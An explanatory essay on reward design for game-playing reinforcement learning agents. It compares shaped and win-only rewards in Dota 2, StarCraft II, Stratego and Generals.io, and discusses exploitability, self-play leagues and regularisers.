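Hand-chosen weights can also work well for reasons that have more to do with the learning algorithm than with the game. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They compared 5,196 reward functions, each of which assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

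Booth and colleagues varied the discount factor, the learning rate (the size of each update) and the algorithm, and found that the rankings of these rewards in one setting were largely uncorrelated with their rankings in another. Some rewards did well with a discount factor of 0.8 and poorly with 0.99. They call this *overfitting* the reward, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

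They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could on the same task, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings themselves. 68% overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm and settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one, even in this tiny world. Many had treated each reward as a grade for a situation, but the algorithm adds rewards up over time. OpenAI's negative reward for kills avoids this mistake because its designers considered the total reward a kill would bring, not whether killing is good or bad.

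OpenAI set its reward weights at the start and made only small changes, so it had fewer chances to overfit them by trial and error. But it adjusted many other settings over months of training with the shaped reward. The win-only run on the full game reused the standard settings with a new horizon. A win-only agent might need a different learning rate or more games per update because its reward signal is much noisier, so part of its disadvantage may come from settings that suited the shaped reward. Booth and colleagues warn about comparisons like this, which change one component and keep everything that was tuned around it.

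### How people beat the one-against-one bot

The bot of 2017 beat several of the best professionals, and Sumail, the top one-against-one player, called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let visitors to a tournament play more than 1,000 games against it and try to win by any means. They found three kinds of weakness:

- A player could get the enemy's creeps to chase them around the map, again and again, until the bot's tower fell to the player's own creeps.
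- Two cheap items made a hero fast enough to kill the bot early, and the player could use that lead to kill it once more.
- Very skilled players could land several hits of one ability in quick succession at the start and kill the bot before it had gained a level.

These are cases of exploitability, not farming, because the bot was trying to win and lost. OpenAI's fixes for similar problems also suggest that the bot hadn't practised some situations enough. When the professional Pajkatt beat the bot by buying a healing item unusually early, OpenAI added that purchase to the training games and didn't change the reward. When a test player kept winning, OpenAI varied the heroes' health, speed and other properties more widely in training, and the player then began to lose.

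The reward may still have contributed to the first weakness. An agent that leads creeps around the map gives up last hits and risks its health long before the tower falls. The shaped reward would discourage agents from trying this in self-play, and if neither side tries it, neither learns to defend against it. A win-only reward wouldn't have this bias, but an agent trained on it might not have discovered the trick either, and OpenAI didn't test this.

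### The Arena

OpenAI knew that its earlier bot had been exploitable, and it announced a public trial to find out whether OpenAI Five was too (OpenAI, 2019). There was some reason to expect that it was. After OG lost to OpenAI Five, OG player N0tail said that his team would surely win at least one of five further games, and more if it could play ten (Irpan, 2019).

The trial, called the Arena, ran from 18 to 21 April 2019. OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, winning 7,215 (99.4%) and losing 42. Berner and colleagues counted the 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. The first human victory came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

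The bots' average win rate against thousands of mostly casual teams is a poor measure of how exploitable they were. Only 29 teams won any games, and GamesBeat reports that these teams won 24% of their games. One team won ten games, almost a quarter of all human victories, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that only three other teams won three in a row. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that the bots were not learning during the event, so a method that beat them once could work again.

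ONE Esports describes how the team with ten wins played. It avoided team fights and attacked along separate lanes, a strategy known as split-pushing. It killed enemy creeps before they reached its base, because buildings are much harder to damage without creeps nearby. Its heroes used invisibility to escape ambushes and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the Ancient was exposed, OpenAI Five was slow to defend it and the team destroyed it quickly.

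Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technology chief, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that hand-written bots have. This seems fair, since the method took five coordinated players and few teams could repeat it. But the method still won repeatedly against an agent that had beaten the world champions.

### Whether the reward was to blame

Split-pushing has the most plausible connection with the reward. At one stage of training, OpenAI's agents tended to gather all five heroes in one lane and fight whoever came. This brought more reward at first but less in the long run, because they lost the resources of the other lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random in training and subtracting 0.15 from the reward for every second a hero spent outside its assigned lanes, so seven seconds outside lost about as much reward as a death. A later test found little benefit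 from this. According to The Wire, the heroes also seemed reluctant to split up in the public games they lost to professional teams in 2018. Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced the style of play.

But the same reward also gave the agents good reasons to defend. Because the enemy's rewards were subtracted from theirs, they lost reward when an enemy destroyed one of their towers or damaged their Ancient, in addition to the penalty of 5 for losing. Leaving the Ancient undefended therefore worked against the shaped reward as well as the goal of winning. The win-only agent also relied on coordinated fights, so a tendency to fight in groups doesn't have to come from rewards for kills.

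The agents' weakness against invisibility looks more like a lack of practice. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reported the same weakness in August 2018, along with poor placement of wards, the items that reveal parts of the map. If the agents seldom used invisibility well against each other, they had little need to learn how to counter it. Scripts chose the agents' purchases, which may have made this worse. According to ONE Esports, Brockman called the scripted parts a weakness that more training wouldn't fix, but he counted invisibility among the things the agents could still learn.

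To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practice, OpenAI would have needed two equally strong agents, one trained with each reward, and the same people trying to beat both. Its win-only agent for the full game was about 100 TrueSkill points weaker than the version that beat OG, so people would have beaten it with ordinary good play, without needing an exploit.

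## StarCraft II and Stratego, and what was added to a win-only reward

OpenAI's win-only Dota 2 agents had only self-play to help them find good strategies. Later agents for StarCraft II and Stratego also learned from the result of the game, but their trainers added recorded human games, opponents trained to find weaknesses, and penalties for moving too far from a reference policy.

### Two rewards and no wins

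In StarCraft II, two players mine resources, spend them on buildings and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, introduced software for training agents on the game and compared two rewards. One gave 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The other gave, at each step, the change in the game's own score. The score adds up a player's unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings. It rises when workers mine and falls when the player loses a unit or building, but spending resources on a soldier leaves it unchanged.

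The agents played StarCraft II on one map against the game's easiest built-in opponent, and a match that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie. Vinyals and colleagues tried three network designs, with 100 runs of 600 million steps for each method, and none of the agents learned to win a match.

The most successful agent trained on the game's result learned to avoid constant losses. It played Terran, a faction whose buildings can fly, and moved them out of the enemy's reach until time ran out. Most agents trained on the score left their starting workers mining and built nothing.

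Each reward therefore led to a degenerate policy. Flying the buildings away made sense under the reward for the result, because a tie is better than a loss and the agent had not found a way to win. Self-play might have given it some early wins, but it trained against a fixed program.

Passive mining was a poor way to raise even the score, because a player who builds more workers mines faster. Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents on a smaller task that rewarded only the resources collected. The best agent averaged 3,978, compared with 6,880 for a novice human player and 7,566 for a professional. The score-trained agents had probably got stuck on the first improvement they found, which was to stop interrupting their workers. This differs from the CoastRunners boat, which outscored people by ignoring the race.

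Even with better learning, the score would not have been a good reward. It works like potential-based shaping, except that there is no reward for the result and the agent keeps its final potential. An agent that maximised this reward would try to end the game with a high score, and might leave a beaten opponent alive so that the agent could keep mining.

### AlphaStar's use of human games

Two years later, AlphaStar reached the top league in StarCraft II, as DeepMind announced in *AlphaStar* (2019). *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that the reward for the result was again 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting.

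A game of StarCraft II involves thousands of actions, and at each step the agent has about 10²⁶ possible choices. Vinyals and colleagues illustrate why exploration is hard with an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but the agent's first clumsy attempts to use them will lose games, so a win-only reward pushes it back to ground units. It is very unlikely to find by chance the long sequence of actions needed to build aircraft and use them well.

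Human games helped with this in three ways:

- **Imitation.** Before any reinforcement learning, the network learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. It then trained further on 16,000 games won by very strong players.
- **A penalty for leaving human play.** During reinforcement learning, the agent lost reward, in effect, when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network.
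- **Rewards for following a human strategy.** The trainers drew a strategy from a human game and gave it to the agent as an input. It consisted of the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and a list of what the player had built or researched during the game. The agent earned extra reward for matching them.

The extra reward for the build order depended on the *edit distance*, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. An agent that built one wrong item but otherwise followed the order would have a distance of 1. The extra reward for the list depended on how many entries differed. Each type of extra reward was active 25% of the time.

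An agent can earn these rewards in a game that it loses, and they are not potential-based, so they could favour a strategy that wins less often. Varying the target strategy reduces this risk because the rewards don't always favour the same one. The versions of AlphaStar that played people online also had no target and chose their own strategies. Unlike OpenAI's team for Dota 2, AlphaStar's trainers didn't have to decide how much a building or a kill was worth.

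Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human games contributed. On their Elo scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, the game's "Very Easy" opponent is rated 418, and its "Elite" opponent is rated 603.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
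| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was weaker than the Very Easy bot. But starting from human play was not enough. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points, while the penalty for departing from human play added another 380, enough to win about 90% of games against the version without it. Human strategies added a further 140 points, but this test doesn't separate the effect of the extra rewards from that of giving the agent a strategy as input.

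These tests used one map and one faction, and they stopped after 10 billion steps. Each agent in the full run processed about 19 times as many steps, based on the training speed that Vinyals and colleagues report. So the rating of 149 doesn't rule out that an agent could learn StarCraft II without human games.

### A league of opponents

Human games gave AlphaStar good strategies to start from, but self-play could still cycle through the same strategies, like a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. In such a cycle, each new version beats the previous one, so the agent keeps earning reward without becoming harder to beat.

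Vinyals and colleagues addressed this with a *league*, a growing pool of opponents. For each of the game's three factions, they trained one *main agent*, one *main exploiter* and two *league exploiters*. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole pool. The researchers regularly added frozen copies of all these agents to the league as new opponents, and had created almost 900 copies by the end of the 44-day run.

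An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. It might learn a reckless early attack that fails against a prepared opponent. If the main agent has no defence, the attack wins, and copies of the exploiter then join the pool. The main agent has to learn a defence or keep losing to them. The trainers reset main exploiters to the imitation network after each copy, which encourages them to find new attacks.

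The main agents played 35% of their games against current agents and 50% against past players in the league. The other 15% were against past exploiters and earlier main agents that they could no longer beat. Past players that beat the agent more often were more likely to be chosen as opponents. An opponent that the agent beats with probability x gets a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p puts more emphasis on the hardest opponents.

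With p = 2, for example, opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time have weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent would play about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games against them. If it chose opponents at random from a large pool, it could do well on average without learning to beat a few rare strategies.

In an ablation without exploiters, agents trained only by self-play had an Elo of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 of agents that also played past opponents. But the agents trained only by self-play forgot more of what they had learned. Vinyals and colleagues measured each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. It was 46% with self-play alone and 71% when agents also played past opponents.

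The exploiters made a larger difference. Vinyals and colleagues measure exploitability by comparing whole leagues. The last column shows the results, and higher values are better.

| Agents in the league | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three kinds | 1,824 | 62% |

AlphaStar's additions therefore dealt with two problems. Extra rewards and human games guided the agent towards strategies it would not have found by itself, and the league exposed weaknesses in the strategies it had found. The reward for winning stayed the same, but the agent now lost games because of weaknesses that had not hurt it when it played against its current self.

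The division isn't strict, because the exploiters also raised the main agents' Elo by 284 points. Human games may also have made the agents more robust by keeping them in practice against strategies that people use. Vinyals and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for using human games, but their ablation of those games measures only strength.

On Battle.net, the game's official online service, the final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8% of human players, compared with 84% for the imitation network alone. The final agents played only 30 games with each faction, under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation doesn't directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. They do have some internal evidence of robustness, since main exploiters became less successful as training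 went on and the main agents improved against separate agents trained to follow particular human strategies.

### Why hidden pieces call for chance

A league takes a lot of compute because most of its agents exist only to train the others. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether well-tuned self-play could work without a league, and they trained their own win-only agent without one. Two Stratego agents were also trained without a league. Their training instead used a *regulariser*, a term that penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy.

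In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's Flag. Players can see where enemy pieces are, but they learn a piece's type only when it fights. A player who always hides the Flag in the same corner is easy to beat once an opponent notices, so a good policy must be partly random. A win-only reward doesn't encourage randomness until an opponent exploits the habit. In self-play, the agent may then switch to another corner and become predictable again.

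Matching pennies is a simple example of the problem. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. If the mismatcher favours tails, the matcher moves towards tails, the mismatcher then moves towards heads, the matcher follows, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. Their choices may average out to half heads, but at most moments an opponent who knows a player's current policy can beat it.

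Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use this game to explain the method behind DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego agent. When a player takes action a and the opponent takes action b, the player's reward becomes

reward = result − η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η log(π_opp(b)/π_opp,ref(b))

Here π(a) is the probability of the player's action under its policy, and π_ref(a) is the probability under the reference policy. The last term is the same calculation for the opponent's action, so each player's penalty is added to the other's reward. η sets how strong the penalty is. With η = 0.2, a player who raises an action's probability from 10% in the reference policy to 40% loses 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.28, in reward each time they take it.

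The penalty grows as a policy moves away from the reference, which damps the chase. Perolat and colleagues prove that in simple games like this one, the two policies settle at a fixed point. At first this is not the equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty still pulls both policies toward the reference. The method therefore makes the fixed point the new reference and repeats.

In Perolat and colleagues' example, both players start from a reference that chooses heads 99.9% of the time. The first two rows of the table are theirs, and the other two are calculated with the same method. The last two columns give the average amount per game that an opponent could win by knowing the policy.

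| Stage | Matcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays heads | Loss to an informed opponent, matcher | Loss to an informed opponent, mismatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one round | 89.6% | 26.3% | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| After two rounds | 47% | 39% | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| After three rounds | 48% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.00 |

After three rounds, the policy has almost no weaknesses left for an opponent to exploit. The extra reward also disappears as the policy and its reference become the same, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio of their action probabilities, which is 0 when the two are equal. Unlike a reward for gold or kills, which favours those throughout training, it does not permanently favour any action.

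AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play is related, but it always measures the departure from the imitation network. This helps keep the agent near strategies that people have found to work, but it pulls the agent towards human play even where another policy would be better.

### DeepNash

DeepNash learned Stratego without human games, by playing about 5.5 billion games against itself. It didn't need them to get started, probably because even poor Stratego players capture pieces and sometimes find the Flag by chance. A StarCraft II agent, by contrast, has to build an army before it can win.

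The neural network gave every legal move some probability, including terrible ones, which created a new weakness. Each such mistake was rare, but Perolat and colleagues noticed that an opponent could make harmless waiting moves until DeepNash blundered. They fixed this by continuing the training with a version of the policy that removed moves with a probability below 3%. An agent thus has to choose unpredictably among good moves without leaving in bad ones that an opponent can wait for.

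DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight Stratego programs. It also won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's all-time ranking. Perolat and colleagues describe its policy as close to an equilibrium, but they could not measure this directly because that would have required finding the best possible reply to the policy, which takes too much computation in Stratego.

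Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that the Gravon games were a weak test. Many strong players had left the site by then, and those who remained didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues were presenting a rival agent, but the championship results support their criticism.

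### Ataraxos

Ataraxos, the agent built by Sokota and colleagues, also learned by self-play from a reward of 1, 0 or −1. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Its developers gradually weakened the regulariser, which penalises departures from a reference policy, instead of repeatedly replacing the reference. For moves, the reference policy picked a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. This is a very poor way to play Stratego, so keeping the penalty strong would hold the agent back.

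They also made the updates to the move network smaller as the penalty weakened, to keep play from swinging back and forth. The agent didn't reach its full strength if they weakened the penalty too slowly. When they weakened it too fast, the agent improved quickly at first but lost most of its variety, then had trouble learning more and was often easy to exploit.

Sokota and colleagues also changed the rules of the training games. On the site where they tested Ataraxos, games end in a draw after 200 moves without a battle, but agents trained with a limit of 100 moves played better, even under the 200-move rule. They suggest that the lower limit discouraged dawdling. They could instead have added a reward for attacking, but the agent might then have attacked just to collect it.

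During a real game, Ataraxos also searches before each move. It guesses what the hidden pieces are, plays out possible continuations using its own policy for both sides, and shifts probability towards the moves that did best. A penalty again keeps the adjusted policy close to the trained one. The ratings below show the effect of removing that penalty.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
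| Search with the penalty | 2,218 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the trained policy | 1,733 |

Without the penalty, searching made the agent far weaker than not searching. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search became too specialised in beating the agent's own network, whose quirks other opponents don't share. This is the clearest evidence of why a regulariser helps against unfamiliar opponents, although it concerns how the agent chooses moves during play rather than how it is trained.

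Ataraxos and DeepNash played the same five existing programs and got nearly the same results. Their results against people differ much more.

| Opponents | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Five programs | Won 97.9% to 100% of games against each | Won 97% to 99% of games against each |
| Players at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Ataraxos and DeepNash never played each other. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Ataraxos used about 163 million training games and cost less than $8,000, while DeepNash cost an estimated $3 million or more.

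The main test of Ataraxos was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He knew that the agent would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen. The series tested exploitability much more directly than AlphaStar's anonymous games did, though 20 games gave him limited time to find and practise a winning method.

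Niemeijer had more time with a version of Ataraxos for Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces per player. He first played 50 games against the agent without search, losing 26, winning 21 and drawing 3. He then played 50 against the version with search, losing 31, winning 14 and drawing 5. This version arranged its pieces the same way, so he already knew something about how it played. Both series relied on one person to find a weakness, whereas the attacks that exposed weaknesses in strong Go programs came from other programs trained to beat them.

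## Generals.io, the closest thing to a controlled comparison

Nobody has reported training Ataraxos on a shaped reward, so we can't tell from its results how much the win-only reward mattered. Two projects by the same group on Generals.io, a browser strategy game, provide better evidence. In both, the group trained agents with and without shaping and had them play each other. In 2025 the group needed shaping to build a good agent. In 2026 its win-only agent became the top-ranked player on the site, although shaping still worked better in a smaller experiment.

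### The game

In Generals.io, two players each start with one cell, the *general*, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and win by capturing the other's general. Both move at once, every half second, by sending half or all but one of the units on a cell into a neighbouring cell. When enemy armies meet, they cancel one for one and the larger one takes the cell. A general produces a unit every second turn, and every 50 turns each cell a player owns gains a unit, so gaining land enlarges a player's army only after a delay. Castles also produce a unit every second turn, but a player loses 40 to 50 units defeating the neutral army that guards one. Players see only their own cells and those next to them, while a scoreboard shows both sides' total land and army. A sample of 10,000 ranked games that Straka and colleagues replayed averaged about 390 turns.

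### A shaped reward on a small budget

An agent that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general on a full-size board. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, had one graphics processor and a simulator that ran about 3,500 steps per second, so they started by training a network to predict players' moves in human games. They kept 16,320 of 347,000 recorded games, choosing shorter ones with at least one highly rated player. The filtering mattered because many recordings showed players standing idle, and a network trained on those learned to do nothing (Straka, 2026, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*).

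The imitation network reached roughly the top 150 on the public ranking. Self-play with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss then raised it to about the top 100, but it always settled on the same style of gathering an army and attacking. Experienced players who defended well could beat it. Straka describes this as a local optimum, like that of the StarCraft II agent that never learns to use aircraft.

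To get the agent out of this trap, Straka and Schmid added potential-based shaping, with the potential

φ = 0.3 φ_land + 0.3 φ_army + 0.4 φ_castle

Each part is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's total to the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Because of the logarithm, having twice the opponent's land adds as much as having half of it subtracts. The agent trained with shaping took fewer unnecessary risks and expanded its territory more. It won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the agent trained by self-play without shaping.

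That figure probably overstates how much stronger the shaped agent was in general. The unshaped agent beat the imitation network in 68.8% of games. If strength were a single number, as Elo assumes, an agent that beat the unshaped one 71.9% of the time would beat the imitation network about 85% of the time, but the shaped agent won only 73.6% of those games. It may have been particularly good against the unshaped agent's reckless style and only somewhat better against humanlike play.

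Straka and Schmid's margin of error, about two percentage points, accounts for luck in the test games but not for differences between training runs. Straka adds that agents trained with other weights on land, army and castles all beat the unshaped agent comfortably, but he gives no figures. These agents played in visibly different ways, with one expanding harder, another hoarding army and a third concentrating on castles. In theory the weights can't change which policy is best, so the different styles show how far the agents still were from it after limited training.

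The final version also trained against a pool of three earlier agents, which always chose their most likely move. When the opponents instead sampled moves from their probabilities, new agents learned to exploit the resulting mistakes rather than play more soundly. The finished agent reached the top 25 and won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the best hand-written program. It won about 10% of its games against players in the top five.

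### Starting the generals close together

In the 2026 project, Straka and colleagues dropped the human games, the reward shaping and the pool of old opponents. They rewrote the simulator to run on a graphics processor at tens of millions of turns per second, and trained a new network from random weights on wins and losses alone.

Even at that speed, training directly on the full game didn't work. Self-play gives the agent an equally weak opponent, but neither player can win without finding the other's general. As in the chain task, the odds of reaching the goal by chance fall steeply with distance, and in the full game the generals are at least 17 steps apart.

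Straka and colleagues therefore began with the generals 2–6 steps apart. Once the agent won at least 60% of games against an opponent that moved at random, they increased the distance to 4–8 steps, then to 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28. The agent still played on randomly generated maps, unlike an agent that starts Pokémon Red from a saved game.

The curriculum replaces the early help that the 2025 agent got from human games, without changing the reward. The trainers still had to know why a first win was so unlikely. In a game where the distance to the goal can't be adjusted, a win-only agent would need another way to start learning.

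The agent also doesn't discount future rewards. Straka explains that with a discount factor below 1, a losing agent stalls to put off the penalty, and a winning one takes risks to collect its reward sooner. Suppose a losing player can either stall and certainly lose after 300 turns, or attack and end the game after 100 turns, with a one-in-ten chance of winning and a loss otherwise.

| Discount factor | Return from stalling | Return from gambling |
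|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| 0.998 | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Without discounting, the agent takes its one chance of winning. With a factor of 0.998, it prefers to lose slowly.

Training games that reached 2,048 turns ended with a reward of 0, so stalling could in principle still help a losing agent, as it did for the StarCraft II agent that flew its buildings away. Stalling would be harder in Generals.io because a general can't move and the winning side's army keeps growing.

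### First on the ladder

The final agent trained for seven days on four GPUs (672 GPU-hours). Straka and colleagues then froze it and entered it on the public ladder, where it played 1,147 rated games under two account names between 8 April and 8 June 2026. One of the accounts was first in each of the ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. Including later games up to 20 September, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 (74%) and 32–18 (64%).

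The size of the agent's lead is less certain. Straka and colleagues recalculated Elo ratings from all the site's ranked games in the period, combining accounts known to belong to the same player. The agent came first by about 140 to 155 points, depending on how quickly the ratings responded to new results. The lead was clearly larger than chance would explain only in the version where ratings changed most slowly. Straka later wrote that the agent had slipped to second. In September, Arnold (2026), who had entered a competition for Generals.io programs, wrote that the maker of the competition's leading entry also had the top-ranked bot on the site.

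These results show that an agent can become extremely strong at this game without any reward for land, army or castles, but they can't show whether shaping would have made it stronger or helped it reach that strength sooner.

### What a lead is worth

Straka and colleagues tested that question on smaller agents, using potential-based shaping with γ = 1. The potential was

Φ = 0.3 × log(army ratio)/log 1.6 + 0.3 × log(land ratio)/log 1.3

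Each ratio is the agent's total divided by the opponent's, and each fraction is limited to the range −1 to 1. The agent therefore gets no extra reward for army beyond 1.6 times the opponent's, or for land beyond 1.3 times. The potential can't exceed 0.6, and it is 0 when the game ends.

Suppose the agent leads by 60 cells to 50 and by 130 units to 100. The land part is 0.3 × log 1.2/log 1.3, or about 0.21, and the army part is 0.3 × log 1.3/log 1.6, or about 0.17, for a total of about 0.38. The table shows the rest of this invented game, in which the agent buys a castle guarded by 45 units, loses its remaining lead, but still wins.

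| What happens | Land | Army | Potential afterwards | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets ahead | 60–50 | 130–100 | 0.376 | +0.376 |
| It takes a castle | 61–50 | 85–100 | 0.124 | −0.252 |
| It falls back to level | 55–55 | 110–110 | 0 | −0.124 |
| It captures the enemy general | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The shaping rewards add up to zero, so the total reward for the game is 1, the same as without shaping. If the agent had won straight from the first row, the reward for the final step would have been 1 − 0.376, or about 0.62. If it had lost its general to a surprise attack at that point, the reward would have been about −1.38. Such losses do happen, because an army can move unseen through the fog to an undefended general.

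One player's potential is always the negative of the other's, so the two can't both gain by cooperating. OpenAI had to subtract the enemy team's reward in Dota 2 to get this property.

Taking the castle brings an immediate penalty of about 0.25, even though the castle replaces the 45 units used to capture it after 90 turns. The 2025 potential had a separate castle term that counteracted this penalty. The 2026 potential has no such term, so it discourages the agent from taking castles until the agent has learned their value.

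### Eight runs

The experiment had eight training runs, four with each reward. Both groups used the same four seeds, the numbers that set the initial weights and the chance events of training, and the runs within each group differed only in their seed. All eight agents had the same network design, the same 18-by-18 boards and the same starting-distance curriculum. Each trained for 24 hours on one processor, completing about 5,000 iterations of playing and updating, and then for another 24 hours, reaching about 10,000. Straka and colleagues saved 13 copies of each agent during training and had every pair of copies play 256 games.

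For the first 1,500 iterations, the shaped agents were behind on average, possibly because the generals start close together early in the curriculum, where a quick attack wins and collecting land delays it. From 2,500 to 6,000 iterations, the shaped agent was ahead in all four pairs with the same seed. Its average lead at 5,000 and 6,000 iterations was 149 Elo, and at 5,000 the shaped agents won 75% of direct games. By 10,000 iterations, their average lead had fallen to 93 Elo and their share of direct games won to 65%.

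The last average combines four pairs with very different results. In two pairs the agents were about level, with differences of +2 and −1 Elo, and in the other two the shaped agent led by 152 and 219. A rough 95% confidence interval from these four differences runs from about −80 to +270 Elo, so the two rewards may do equally well by this point. The evidence from the middle of training is somewhat stronger because the shaped agent led in all four pairs, though this would happen by chance one time in 16 if the rewards were equally good.

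An earlier version of the paper reported nearly the opposite. Over three runs per reward, shaping slowed the agent early and destabilised it late, and Straka and colleagues concluded that shaping had started to hurt at this scale. Straka repeats that claim. In the later experiment, shaping again slowed the agent early but did not destabilise it late, which is a good reason to be careful with conclusions from three or four runs.

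Straka and colleagues hypothesize that the gap narrows further with more training, but they have not shown this. Their final agent played about 15 times as many training turns as any of these eight, and they trained no shaped agent at that scale. The average gap did narrow between the middle and the end of the experiment. But two pairs were level and two were far apart, so another possibility is that some win-only runs catch up and others stay stuck.

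Two long runs that Straka describes give the hypothesis some indirect support. They compared values of λ, a PPO parameter that controls how far the agent relies on its own value estimates instead of waiting for later results. The agent with λ = 0.7 was ahead for the first 70 hours, and then the agent with λ = 0.9, which puts more weight on actual results, overtook it and kept extending its lead. So in this game an agent with quicker feedback can lead for days and still end up weaker. The eight reward runs stopped after 48 hours, though they used smaller boards and a smaller network.

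The experiment also left out the data filtering used for the final agent, which learned only from the quarter of its moves whose outcomes differed most from its forecasts. Many games are decided long before they end, and the remaining moves teach little. In a separate 24-hour test, agents that discarded some of their data this way finished 150 to 250 Elo above agents that used all of it. Filtering and shaping both help an agent find the moves that mattered, so shaping might add less to an agent that already filters. Nobody has reported testing the two together.

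### What else changed between the papers

The 2026 agent won 22 of 23 games against the final 2025 agent and lost the other to a connection failure. This is very weak evidence about the reward's effect, because almost everything else had changed too.

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Result plus potential | Result only |
| Start of training | Imitation of human games | Random weights, generals close together |
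| Simulator | About 3,500 steps per second | Tens of millions of steps per second |
| Hardware | One H100 for 36 hours | Four H200s for seven days |
| Experience | About 143 million samples | At least 80 billion samples |
| Network | Convolutional, mostly frozen during self-play | Transformer, trained throughout |
| Opponents | A pool of three earlier agents | Its current self |
| Data used for updates | All of it | The most surprising quarter |
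| Weights used in matches | The latest | A running average over training |

The 80 billion figure is calculated from the paper's settings. By that figure, the 2026 agent trained on more than 500 times as much play, which is probably the most important difference. Straka regards both imitation and shaping as workarounds for a simulator that couldn't produce enough finished games.

The two projects' direct comparisons of shaped and unshaped agents agree more closely than their headline results. Shaped agents won 72% of games against unshaped ones in 2025, and 75% in the middle of the 2026 experiment. Both comparisons used agents with little training compared with the final 2026 agent. Someone training an agent on one processor for a few days would benefit from shaping in this game, while someone with far more computing power can do without it.

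Shaping may have helped the two projects for different reasons. In 2025 it corrected an aggressive style that Straka thinks the agent rushed into after learning to imitate human play. The agents in the 2026 experiment never learned by imitation, and the results cover only their playing strength, so it is unclear whether the win-only agents went through an aggressive phase and, if so, whether shaping shortened it.

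### Penalties that an agent never gets back

The potentials in both Generals.io projects cancel out by the end of the game. *MiniHedgemony*, a student project by Wang and Soatto for a Stanford course, tried additions to the reward that don't cancel out. Its game is a 20-turn simplification of Hedgemony, a wargame from the research organisation RAND about dividing limited defence resources. An attacker and a defender choose their actions at the same time, with only partial information.

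Wang and Soatto trained some agents on the game's own scoring rules. For others, they added either a larger penalty for bad outcomes or a penalty for taking actions, hoping to make the agents more cautious or economical. With the game's own scoring, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. With either added penalty, the agents explored less and often played passively until time ran out. In some runs, both sides learned to protect their scores instead of competing.

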